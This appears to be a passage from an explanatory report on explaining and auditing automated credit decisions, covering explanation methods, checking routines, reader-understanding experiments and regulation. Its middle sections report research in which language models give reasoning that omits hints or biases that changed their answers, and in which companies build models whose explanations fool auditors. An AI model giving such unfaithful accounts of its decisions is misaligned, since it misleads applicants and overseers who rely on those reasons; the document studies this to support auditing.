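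The theorems set a low bar for calling an explanation informative. It needs only some chance of ruling out even one combination of results for a random group of other applicants, and the group can be huge. The proof for SHAP on trees limited to 20 questions in a row relies on a group of about a million. The negative results, however, concern what Ana can know for certain. They don't show how often she would be wrong if she guessed, and a model trained on real borrowers may behave more like Model A than Model B. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful hints when a developer is looking for bugs, but they object to relying on them where people need a dependable answer. The lender doesn't have to rely on them, because it can run the model at 11 per cent and check the result.

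### Fooling the methods

Well before these theorems, in 2020, Slack and colleagues showed that a dishonest company can fool both LIME and SHAP. Pratama and Tseng (2026) note in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* that the trick depends on the unrealistic applications these programs feed to a model. A lender could build a model that recognises such applications and scores them fairly while discriminating against real people. The same trick could fool a checker who only replaces inputs, so the checker should also compare real applicants who differ in the disputed input.

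*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, by Krishna and colleagues, first posted in 2022 and published in 2024, describes how different methods often give different explanations of the same decision, even when nobody is being dishonest. Günther and colleagues summarise later work that has made the outlook worse. In 2024, one group showed that a company can develop a model so that its explanations always look harmless, and another showed that outsiders have difficulty auditing explanations afterwards.

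Pratama and Tseng used a public set of 32,581 loan applications to measure how much two explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, disagree. They trained a model that combines five others and explained it with both methods. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but two random lists of ten would share about six, because the model had only 17 inputs. Their rankings of the inputs agreed so weakly that the agreement could be chance. A lender whose letters list the top four reasons could therefore give different reasons if it switched methods.

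### A language model that rewords the reasons

Companies increasingly use language models to turn computed explanations into letters. In lending, for example, a credit model makes the decision, SHAP calculates how much each input contributed, and a language model writes the letter. This helps a checker, who can compare the letter with the SHAP values.

Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four most important inputs to their credit model's calculation and whether each raised or lowered the applicant's risk. They told it to avoid jargon and numbers, and used settings that remove randomness from its choice of words. In one case they audited, the explanation described three of the four inputs as raising the applicant's risk when they had lowered it. One case from a model with 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, can't show how often this happens, but it does show that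 careful instructions and fluent output aren't enough to make an explanation accurate.

An explanation can easily get wrong whether a factor helped or hurt an applicant, because that depends on the comparison. Income always adds points in the formula, so a language model given only the formula might write that Ana's income helped her, even though it counted against her compared with the average applicant.

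*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five language models, from small ones to more capable commercial ones. The language models wrote explanations of unfavourable predictions for 100 people from each of four datasets, on credit, employment, school performance and law school. The prediction models never used protected characteristics such as sex or race, but the researchers gave the language models each person's true characteristics in one version, none in another, and a false value for one of them in a third.

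The letters differed between social groups for two reasons. First, some contained plausible but false statements, which tended to be triggered by facts that were more common in some groups than in others. A more faithful language model removed these differences. Second, when the prompt included someone's protected characteristics, the model explained less, or wrote more negatively, to people from groups that have faced discrimination or are stereotypically expected to do badly. Leaving the characteristics out mostly solved the second problem but not the first, so a lender should omit sex, age and nationality from the prompt and still check the letters.

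Software can do much of the checking. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one language model extracts the rank, direction and value of every input mentioned in the finished text. The system compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatch back for correction. This would catch "your income helped you" if the table showed the opposite. It could miss an invented cause, such as "your card use suggests that you are struggling to manage your money", because the rank, direction and value could all be right. A person still has to look for claims with no counterpart in the table.

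### A language model that explains its own decision

A lender could instead give the whole application to a language model and ask it to decide and state its reasons. The checker then has no table to compare those reasons with. Many such models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a record of how they reached the decision. Researchers test whether the reasoning is accurate by adding something to the input that influences the decision and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

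Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 by biasing language models with cues such as a suggested answer or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

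Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each hint. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, another language model read its reasoning and judged whether it openly relied on the hint. It judged that the reasoning did so in 70 per cent of the 10,276 cases in which a written hint changed the answer, with individual models ranging from 40 to 90 per cent.

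| What the hint told the model | Reasoning that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The models' explanations were more likely to mention rule-breaking, such as using a stolen answer key, than social pressure, such as a professor's opinion. This matters to a lender because a loan officer's remark that an applicant "seems reliable" is closer to social pressure.

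For someone like Ana, the gap between the reasoning and the final answer matters more. Young searched for words connected with the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. A keyword search is crude, because a model can mention a hint without relying on it. But a refused applicant normally sees only the answer, so the lender should keep the reasoning and compare it with the answer.

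The percentages also depend heavily on how the cases are classified. A second method of classifying the same cases raised the overall rate from 70 to 83 per cent. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75 per cent, compared with Anthropic's 39. Young thinks more explicit hints, a changed model and a looser definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference. More recent commercial models still follow planted hints, though less often when the hint is wrong. Several of the newest show only a summary of their reasoning, so when the summary doesn't mention the hint, an outside checker can't tell whether the full reasoning did.

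*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test in which researchers insert a sentence into a model's reasoning, such as an instruction to avoid naming Einstein, with a mild or an outrageous justification. They then check whether the model follows the instruction and whether it reports why. The inserted sentences reliably changed what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose this influence.

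Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, this may show only that the reasoning is incomplete, since any short account of a model's vast number of calculations has to leave things out. They applied other tests to reasoning that the hint test had marked as unfaithful, such as replacing the whole text with three dots to see whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of this reasoning counted as faithful under another test. They also had the models answer the same question many times. When the hint came from a professor, one model had close to a 90 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while two others stayed below 50 per cent. For hints in hidden data or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference.

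The objection is a good reason not to call all such reasoning worthless, but it doesn't help the lender much, because Ana gets one letter, not 16. If that letter leaves out the fact that changed the decision, she can't contest that fact, whether the letter is unfaithful or merely incomplete.

Multiple-choice questions are also very different from lending decisions. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 2,500 synthetic loan applications, along with hiring and university admission cases. They made two versions of each application that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's religion or how formally she wrote, and counted how often the decision changed. They also checked whether the model had cited that difference as a reason.

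Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants, but cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed with religion. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant but outweighed by good credit for the other. Gemma 3 27B approved applications written in a formal tone 4.4 points more often. Five of the seven models favoured women in at least one version of the loan test without citing sex as a reason.

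These models are older than today's leading ones, and some of the paired applications may have differed in more than the researchers intended. The method can also find only the influences that a person or program tests for. But it caught 85 per cent of the hidden preferences in a trial where the researchers told a model to secretly favour certain applicants. It also needs no access to the model's workings, so a lender can run it on a commercial product. Another option is to calculate SHAP values for the language model's decisions and compare them with its stated reasons, as *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) proposes.

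### A checking routine

Someone who did not write the letters should check them. The checker needs access to the model, the data on file and each letter as the applicant received it.

1. Turn the letter into claims that could be false. "The main reason is your card use" becomes "replacing her card use with the average applicant's raises her score more than replacing any other input". If nobody can write such a claim for a sentence, delete the sentence or rewrite it.

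2. Reproduce the decision. Run the stored application through the version of the model that made it. If Ana's score doesn't come out at 26, the letter may be explaining a different model.

3. Replace the inputs that the letter blames, first one at a time and then together. Then keep only those inputs and replace the rest. If an input that the letter leaves out matters in any of these tests, decide whether the purpose of the letter requires it.

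4. Run every counterfactual. For Ana, try each whole percentage of card use from 0 to 13. The scorecard gives 56 points at 0 per cent, exactly 50 at 12 and 49.5 at 13, so "12 per cent or less" is correct. With the late payment removed, 28 per cent also gives exactly 50. For a black box, test small changes in the other inputs too, since Ana's income and time at her address won't stand still while she repays her card.

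5. Explain a sample of decisions again with a second method, and run any method that involves chance several times. Where the main reason changes, go back to the model and test the competing reasons directly. Don't let staff pick the version that is easiest to defend.

6. If a language model worded the letter, compare every input, direction, rank and figure with the computed explanation. Strike out any cause or judgement of character that the computation doesn't contain. Compare error rates, length and tone between groups of applicants.

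7. If a language model made the decision, treat its stated reasons as claims to test. Change one fact at a time across many applications, including facts that should make no difference, such as a name or a spelling mistake. Any fact that regularly flips decisions without appearing in the reasons means that the letters are leaving something out.

8. Check letters at random as well as those that draw complaints, because applicants can't complain about errors they can't see. If the checker finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen letters, the lender can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one letter in a hundred contains an error that these checks would catch. Start the count again whenever the model, the explanation software or the language model changes.

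## Testing whether laypeople understand the explanation

Even if a checker has confirmed every sentence in Ana's letter, the lender still doesn't know whether applicants will understand it. To find out, the lender has to give the letter to people like them and see what they can do with it. Asking them whether the letter is clear is not enough, because people often believe they have understood an explanation when they haven't.

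### Four measures of understanding

| Measure | What the reader does | Example for Ana's letter | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the tool's output for a new case | Would the lender have approved Ana at 20 per cent card use? | A reader can be right for the wrong reason |
| Questions about content | Separates what the explanation says from what it leaves open | Does card use count most for every applicant? | If most of the right answers are "cannot tell", a reader can do well by always choosing that |
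| Finding an error | Notices a wrong fact or a faulty output | Ana's card statement shows 35 per cent. Which line of the letter is wrong? | A fault may stand out even to someone who doesn't understand it |
| Self-report | Rates her own understanding | "I understand why the lender refused me" | A reader may feel that she understands because the format is familiar |

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an early experiment that compared self-reported understanding with quiz results. The 199 participants studied a linear model that sorted applicants to an American graduate school into four grades, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Some participants could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while others could only browse a fixed set of profiles. Some people in each group also saw a bar chart showing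 how the details added up to the decision. In the quiz, participants predicted decisions and the effects of changes. They also answered questions about unnamed attributes, so they couldn't rely on their general ideas about admissions.

People who could change the details scored higher on the quiz and felt they understood more, but took longer. The bar chart raised quiz scores but not self-reported understanding. Neither feature changed how much people trusted the model's decisions.

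### Why people think they understand

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study, summarises their procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these things work, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanisms. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, stories such as film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

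This may be because people answer an easier question than the one on the form. In an example from *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker asks, "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. Similarly, an applicant who ticks "I understand how the lender decided" may mean only that she knows whom to call about the decision.

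In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion among readers of AI explanations. Their participants played private lenders on a loan website. A table listed 16 loan requests with the AI's estimate of each borrower's risk of default. Shading in the cells showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the estimate, according to SHAP. A moderator guided 40 people through the study by video call, and another 107 did it alone online. At each stage, participants rated their understanding of the model as a whole from 1 to 7.

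| When participants rated themselves | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the AI's estimates without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the AI's estimate would fall into, and two asked for the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Someone who guessed would get 1.86 right on average. The moderated group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66, so both groups had learned something from the explanations, but much less than they thought. The online participants finished the study less sure of their understanding than they had been before they saw any explanation.

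This is only a partial replication. Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly in the moderated group but not online, where confidence fell only after people saw their results. Some of that fall may have been disappointment at a poor mark. The online participants also spent less time writing, an average of 6.7 minutes compared with 10.9 in the moderated group. So a lender that tests its letter online can't assume that readers will notice what they don't understand when they put the letter into their own words.

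Some researchers still rely on self-reports alone. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts and images that explained a model's output, each with and without a text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Ratings improved in all seven settings, including credit risk, and improved most among people with the least experience of such explanations.

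These participants may really have understood more, since some of the charts are hard to read without help, but nobody tested them. Chromik's online participants also raised their ratings by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale when they first saw explanations, but then answered only a third of the test questions correctly.

Trust may also have risen because of what the text said about accuracy. Truss and his co-authors had told the language model to mention any known improvements, so the text for a tool that inspects circuit boards said that such images had helped inspectors find 93 per cent of defects instead of 82. That could make a reader trust the tool more without helping her to read the image.

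### A correct explanation is not enough

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a faithful explanation helps. The researchers invented an AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes. A line's class depended on whether a peak or a valley had been added to one short stretch of it. The rest of the line had similar bumps, so participants needed a coloured overlay to find that stretch. For one group, the overlay was in exactly the right place. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that it covered 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the stretch.

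The 200 participants practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answer for 20 more without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
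| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Even with a fully correct overlay, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, and many of the others did little better than the 10 expected from guessing. When the overlay was 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15 right. The researchers could not tell whether lowering its correctness from 100 to 85 per cent did any harm, because scores in both groups varied so widely.

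A lender should therefore check that a letter is faithful before paying people to read it. If readers do badly with an inaccurate letter, the lender can't tell whether the wording or the inaccuracy caused the problem. But accuracy alone didn't help most of Baer's participants, even though all of them had at least a bachelor's degree. The overlay showed them where to look but not what to look for. Ana's letter should be easier to understand because it states the reason in words.

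Some of Baer's participants also predicted correctly but could not describe the pattern. Of the 23 who did well with the correct overlay, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some may have recognised the shapes without finding words for them. Others may have used a different rule that happened to work, like the person in Popowski's experiment who predicted the ranking of posts from their length. A test of Ana's letter should therefore ask for reasons as well as predictions.

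Self-ratings were least useful where the explanations were worst. In the 70 per cent group, 40 per cent of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37 per cent in the 55 per cent group, although hardly any of them could name the pattern. Self-ratings were somewhat related to test scores when the overlay was fully correct, but almost unrelated in the other groups.

### What readers add for themselves

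People can also read an explanation correctly and then draw conclusions that it doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The participants saw three explanations of why an AI had given an applicant called Alex a score of 31 for a higher credit limit. These were a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation, and a set of curves that each showed how Alex's score would change if one fact about him changed and the rest stayed the same.

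Participants generally understood what each explanation showed. When a question went beyond what the explanation covered, they rarely said they couldn't tell and instead made an assumption. Seven of the nine assumed that the facts in the counterfactual explanation were the ones that had counted most towards the original score. All nine judged each fact's importance from the steepness or shape of its curve. One participant saw that three facts had lowered Alex's score and concluded that the values of those facts were too low and that Alex should raise them.

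That last mistake would hurt Ana, because her high card use lowered her score. Her letter prevents the mistake by giving a lower level of card use that would have been enough for approval. The letter also names card use as both the main reason and the thing to change, so a reader who assumes that these are always the same will be right about Ana only by luck. If the lender had compared her with applicants at the cut-off, the main reason would have been her income, and the same reader might have thought the letter contradicted itself.

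Extra information did not reliably correct these mistakes. When the nine participants saw all three explanations side by side, they often stuck with the one they liked best and used the others to confirm what they already believed. They also tried a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation, but many misunderstandings remained because the chatbot didn't tell them why their first explanation couldn't answer the question.

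Xuan and his colleagues then built a chatbot that does tell them, and tested it on 316 people online. Each person studied either the feature attribution or the curves for two practice applicants. Some had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed, while others could also question one of two versions of the chatbot. The researchers took the chatbot away and asked ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answers to four questions. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

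| Help during practice | Unanswerable questions recognised, feature attribution | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
|---|---|---|
| A short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that said what the explanation couldn't answer, and why | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also supplied an explanation with the answer | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With the feature attribution, the full chatbot also raised scores on the answerable questions from 67.6 to 80.4 per cent, so participants had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell". Practice may explain some of the improvement, because chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each practice applicant and spent about six minutes longer on the study. But users of both chatbots took about the same time, so practice is unlikely to explain why the full version worked better. Even with the full version, people got more than a third of the unanswerable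 questions wrong.

### Ranges and single figures

Ana's letter gives a range, "12 per cent of your card limit or less", whereas many counterfactual explanations would give only the figure 12. Two experiments tested whether ranges help people understand a tool and got different results.

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, asked 252 laypeople to imagine applying for loans. Participants saw a series of refusals with counterfactual explanations that used either ranges or single figures, and answered twelve questions about getting a different decision. People who saw ranges got more answers right, felt more confident and reported better understanding. The format of the explanation (bare numbers, sentences or pictures) made no significant difference to understanding.

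For the three-part experiment in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) gave 236 people a harder task about house prices in the Netherlands. Depending on their group, participants saw ranges, single counterfactuals, a feature attribution or no explanation.

1. Participants saw 20 houses with the AI's price and their group's explanation, and estimated the true price. The range group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations, but the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another.
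2. They saw 20 more houses without the AI's price, and estimated both the true price and what the AI would say. No group was significantly better than another at either.
3. For another 30 houses, they chose whether to rely on the AI or on themselves. The range group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, but only when everyone could see all the facts about the house.

The researchers treat the smaller errors in the first part as evidence of better understanding. That is doubtful, because participants could see the AI's price and generally did better when they followed it. People who saw ranges may have stayed closer to that price, which would fit their choices in the third part. The predictions in the second part are a better test of whether participants understood the AI, and seeing ranges did not significantly improve those predictions.

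The two experiments probably conflict in large part because their tasks differed. VanNostrand's participants had to judge yes-or-no decisions based on four facts, and a range nearly answers that kind of question directly. Röber's participants had to use explanations of earlier houses to estimate the price of a new one from ten facts. Ana's lender can reasonably expect a range to help her work out whether 10 per cent would have been enough, but not to teach her how the lender scores other people.

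VanNostrand and colleagues found that people who reported better understanding answered more questions correctly. This seems to conflict with the illusion of explanatory depth, but the difference between the two tasks may also explain that. People may be fairly good at judging whether they can use a range and much worse at judging whether they know how a model works, just as Rozenblit and Keil's participants were more realistic about procedures than about mechanisms. VanNostrand and colleagues' finding also doesn't rule out general overconfidence, because if everyone rated themselves two points too high, the people who understood most would still give the highest ratings.

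### Finding the disadvantaged group

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked laypeople to find bias in a program that suggests job vacancies. The participants were 35 human resources staff and 35 people looking for work. They used a dashboard that shows four measures of fairness for each group of job seekers and combines them into an overall score. The researchers invented the 10,000 job seekers in the dashboard and built in biases by age, gender and language.

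No established test of understanding existed, so the researchers wrote one with nine questions worth 12.5 points in total. Questions about facts carried 16 per cent of the points, predictions 36 per cent, and explanations in the participant's own words 48 per cent. Guessing was less useful because six questions were open-ended and the other three included "I don't know" as an option. Participants took the test after a tutorial and again after using the dashboard. The median score rose only from 39.6 to 43.2 per cent, and some of that rise could be due to practice, since everyone answered the same questions twice.

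Even so, 42 of the 70 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic of their choice. Of the rest, 14 gave a wrong or very vague answer and 14 an unclear one, typically "gender" when the answer was "women". People with higher test scores were no more likely to find the right group, but people who spent longer on the task were. The dashboard makes the worst-scoring group easy to see, so participants could find it without knowing what the measures meant. They might have found it harder to justify a choice between two measures.

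Participants who already knew something about fairness measures, statistics or graphs felt that they understood the dashboard better, but their test scores were hardly higher. The human resources staff did no better than the job seekers. Seven people said the most helpful part of the dashboard was a diagram of how the characteristics influence one another, but only two of them had used it for its intended task. If readers praise a diagram in Ana's letter, the lender should check whether they used it.

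### A test for Ana's letter

The lender can test its letter on 120 adults who have applied for credit and have no training in statistics, computing or lending. The group should include people who left school early, older people and people who speak the letter's language as a second language. Most participants in these experiments were better educated than this group would be. Nearly all of Röber's participants had a degree, and 59 per cent of those in the GPT-5.6 Sol study said they used AI explanation tools at least weekly. Only 75 of that study's 128 participants passed all the checks for attention and honesty, so the lender should include such checks and decide beforehand whom to exclude.

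Half of the 120 participants, chosen at random, read the new letter. The rest are the control group and read the old letter, which omitted what counted against Ana. All participants imagine being Ana and keep their letter during the test, since she could keep hers.

**Open questions.** These come first, because multiple-choice answers can give away what the reader missed. They follow the tasks that the lender set for the letter:

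- What scored the application?
- What counted most against Ana?
- What figure did the lender have for it?
- Where would you send proof that the late payment wasn't hers?
- What change would have got her the loan?

Before anyone takes the test, the lender should write down which answers it will accept. For example, "her credit card" is too vague an answer to the second question, since it could mean that she should not have one. Two people should mark the answers separately, without knowing how well the reader said she understood the explanation.

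Each reader then sees 20 versions of Ana's application in random order and predicts whether the lender would have approved each one. Everything else about her stays the same.

| Late payment on record? | Card use (%) | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 | Approve |
| Yes | 16, 19, 22, 25, 28 | Refuse |
| No | 16, 19, 22, 25, 28 | Approve |
| No | 32, 36, 40, 50, 60 | Refuse |

A reader needs 15 correct answers to beat guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would get 15 or more only 2.1 per cent of the time, but 14 or more 5.8 per cent of the time. A score of 15 doesn't prove that she understood the letter, however. Someone who ignores the late payment and approves everyone with card use up to 12, 20 or 28 per cent gets exactly 15 right. A member of the control group could do this just by assuming that low card use is good. The lender should therefore set the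 pass mark at 18, which a reader is unlikely to reach unless she has used both figures in the letter.

**What the letter leaves open.** The next six questions have three possible answers: "yes", "no" and "the letter doesn't say".

| Question | Correct answer for the new letter |
|---|---|
| Would removing the late payment have been enough on its own? | No |
| Does the average applicant use less of their card limit than Ana? | Yes |
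| Can a member of staff change the decision? | Yes |
| Does card use count most for every applicant? | The letter doesn't say |
| Would an income of €40,000 have been enough on its own? | The letter doesn't say |
| Will the lender approve Ana if she applies next spring with card use of 12 per cent? | The letter doesn't say |

The lender should score the two halves separately, because someone who always chose "the letter doesn't say" would answer every question in the second half correctly. The control group needs its own answer key, since the old letter doesn't contain the answer to any of these questions.

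Finally, the lender tests whether readers can find an error by giving them a page of Ana's own records. For half of each group, her card statement for the relevant month shows that she owed €1,750 of her €5,000 limit, which is 35 per cent, not 60. For the other half, the records match the new letter. The lender asks readers whether the letter contains a mistake and what they would do about it. The lender needs the matching records to detect people who report a mistake whatever they see.

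Readers should also rate their understanding just after reading the letter and again at the end. These ratings don't count towards the result, but they help the lender find readers who are confident but wrong. If someone is sure that 20 per cent card use would have been enough, for example, the lender should ask her which sentence gave her that idea.

The lender must also decide in advance how many readers have to succeed. If it wants more than 70 per cent of applicants to be able to do each task, it should require at least 49 of the 60 people with the new letter to answer each open question correctly, and at least 49 to get 18 or more predictions right. If only 70 per cent of all applicants could do a task, 49 or more people in a group of 60 would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. The error task has only 30 readers for each set of records, so its results are better for finding problems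 than for setting a pass mark.

The control group, which reads the old letter, shows how much of the success is due to the new one. Its readers can't give the lender's figure for card use because the old letter doesn't contain it, so a difference on that question is expected. The prediction questions allow a better comparison, since readers of either letter can attempt them with common sense. With 60 readers in each group, a gap of less than about 18 percentage points in the share who pass could be due to chance.

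If the letter fails the test, the lender should rewrite the sentences that misled people and test the new version on different readers. Where readers invented an answer, Xuan's results suggest telling them that they can't work it out from the information given, and then adding what is missing. For example, if many readers think that an income of €40,000 would have been enough, the lender could add: "You can't tell from the card figures above what income you would have needed. With everything else the same, it was €70,000."

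## Deciding whether a tool its operators cannot interpret may be used

Loan officers, as well as applicants, need to understand a tool that scores loan applications. When a score is borderline, an officer decides whether to follow it, perhaps with forty other files to review that day. If she can't tell a sound score from a faulty one, her review doesn't protect anyone from the tool's errors. Officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had the same problem because they had to review families' claims without knowing why software had flagged them.

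Many people conclude that an organisation should not use a tool that its operators cannot interpret. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An organisation can use a tool safely only if the operators notice when it is wrong or when a case is outside its range.
2. Operators can notice this only if they can interpret the tool's outputs.
3. Therefore, an organisation cannot safely use a tool whose outputs its operators cannot interpret.

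The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one premise. But two people who accept it may still disagree, because "interpret" has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, operators must know what an output means, what it is based on and when not to rely on it. On the strong reading, they must also be able to follow how the model gets from input to output.

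The loan officer meets the weak requirement if she knows that Ana's 26 is a points total, not a 26 per cent chance of repayment, that it depends partly on a credit bureau's report, and that the scorecard is unreliable for people without a credit card. She can know all this without seeing the formula, but she would have to work through the formula herself to meet the strong requirement.

The weak version of the second premise is true almost by definition, since someone who doesn't know when to distrust an output can't interpret it in this sense. The strong version is a factual claim about people, and the apartment experiments are evidence against it, since seeing the formula never helped participants correct its error. Few people would dispute the weak argument, but rejecting every neural network requires the strong one, which needs its own defence.

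### Software that advises American doctors

In the United States, software that advises health professionals can be exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it is intended to let them check its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires that a professional be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. The software must also support her judgement instead of replacing it. It must work from ordinary medical information and must not analyse medical images or continuous signals such as a heart trace.

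The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets that last criterion in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it reissued on 29 January. It recommends that developers give doctors:

- the software's purpose, and the users and patients it is for
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested it, including any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely
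- the relevant facts about the patient, including any that are missing or unexpected.

Most of this concerns the weak reading. One of the FDA's examples is software that uses the age and daily step count of someone with chronic lung disease to suggest follow-up, such as a breathing test. It shows the doctor how the patient compares with similar people and warns the doctor if many days of step data are missing. The developer summarises how the software uses the two inputs, but the doctor doesn't have to be able to repeat the calculation.

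The FDA moves towards the strong reading when it adds that doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the logic applied to the patient, for example which clinical guideline criteria she met. A neural network has no such criteria to show, so its developer can't be sure that good documentation would be enough.

FDA thinks urgent tools cannot meet the criterion, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that estimates someone's long-term risk of heart disease may therefore escape regulation, but software that estimates the risk for the next 24 hours will not. FDA is concerned that doctors will rely too much on software, which it calls automation bias and thinks gets worse under time pressure. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that FDA supports this concern with a single article from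 2004. But more recent experiments have found automation bias among doctors, so there is more evidence for the concern than FDA cites.

Software that fails any of the criteria is a medical device, and FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. FDA can still authorise such software for use. It has authorised more than a thousand AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology, although a radiologist can't follow how a neural network marks a suspected tumour. In effect, FDA leaves the checking to doctors when they can do it, and otherwise does more of it itself.

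The exemption covers only advice to professionals. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device, however clear its explanations are.

### What the EU requires for human oversight

The EU's AI Act addresses the same problem through the design of high-risk systems. *Article 13* (European Commission) requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate, but they must include information that helps explain its outputs only "where applicable".

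*Article 14* (European Commission) covers the people who oversee the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Someone could do all of this without following how the model reaches its outputs. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* reproduces an introductory recital of the Act that goes a little further, calling for designs that let deployers "understand how the AI system works". But recitals don't create duties of their own, and a general description of the system might satisfy this one.

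Article 14 also contains a safeguard that doesn't depend on understanding the model. When a system identifies people remotely, for example from camera footage, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. They can compare the faces without knowing how the software matched them. The rule doesn't apply to police, border, migration or asylum work where it is disproportionate under national or EU law.

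A supplier may not sell a high-risk system that fails these requirements, so the EU is stricter here than the United States. According to the European Commission, the requirements take effect in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

Even the weak requirement can be hard to meet when one company builds a tool on another's model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers. They chose a difficult case, recruitment software that uses an outside company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The software's supplier is responsible for complying with the high-risk rules, but it may not be able to get the technical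 information it needs from the model's maker. The employer then has less information for overseeing the tool. More training for recruiters won't provide the missing information, which the model's maker holds.

### Weapons and aircraft

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has switched them on. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban some of them and restrict all others. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* calls for a ban on those whose functioning and effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". The ICRC also wants to ban those that target people.

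The word "functioning" suggests the strong reading, but the ICRC's legal reasoning mainly concerns effects. The laws of war prohibit weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. If a weapon's behaviour can change after activation in ways its user can't predict, the user may be unable to direct it or limit its effects.

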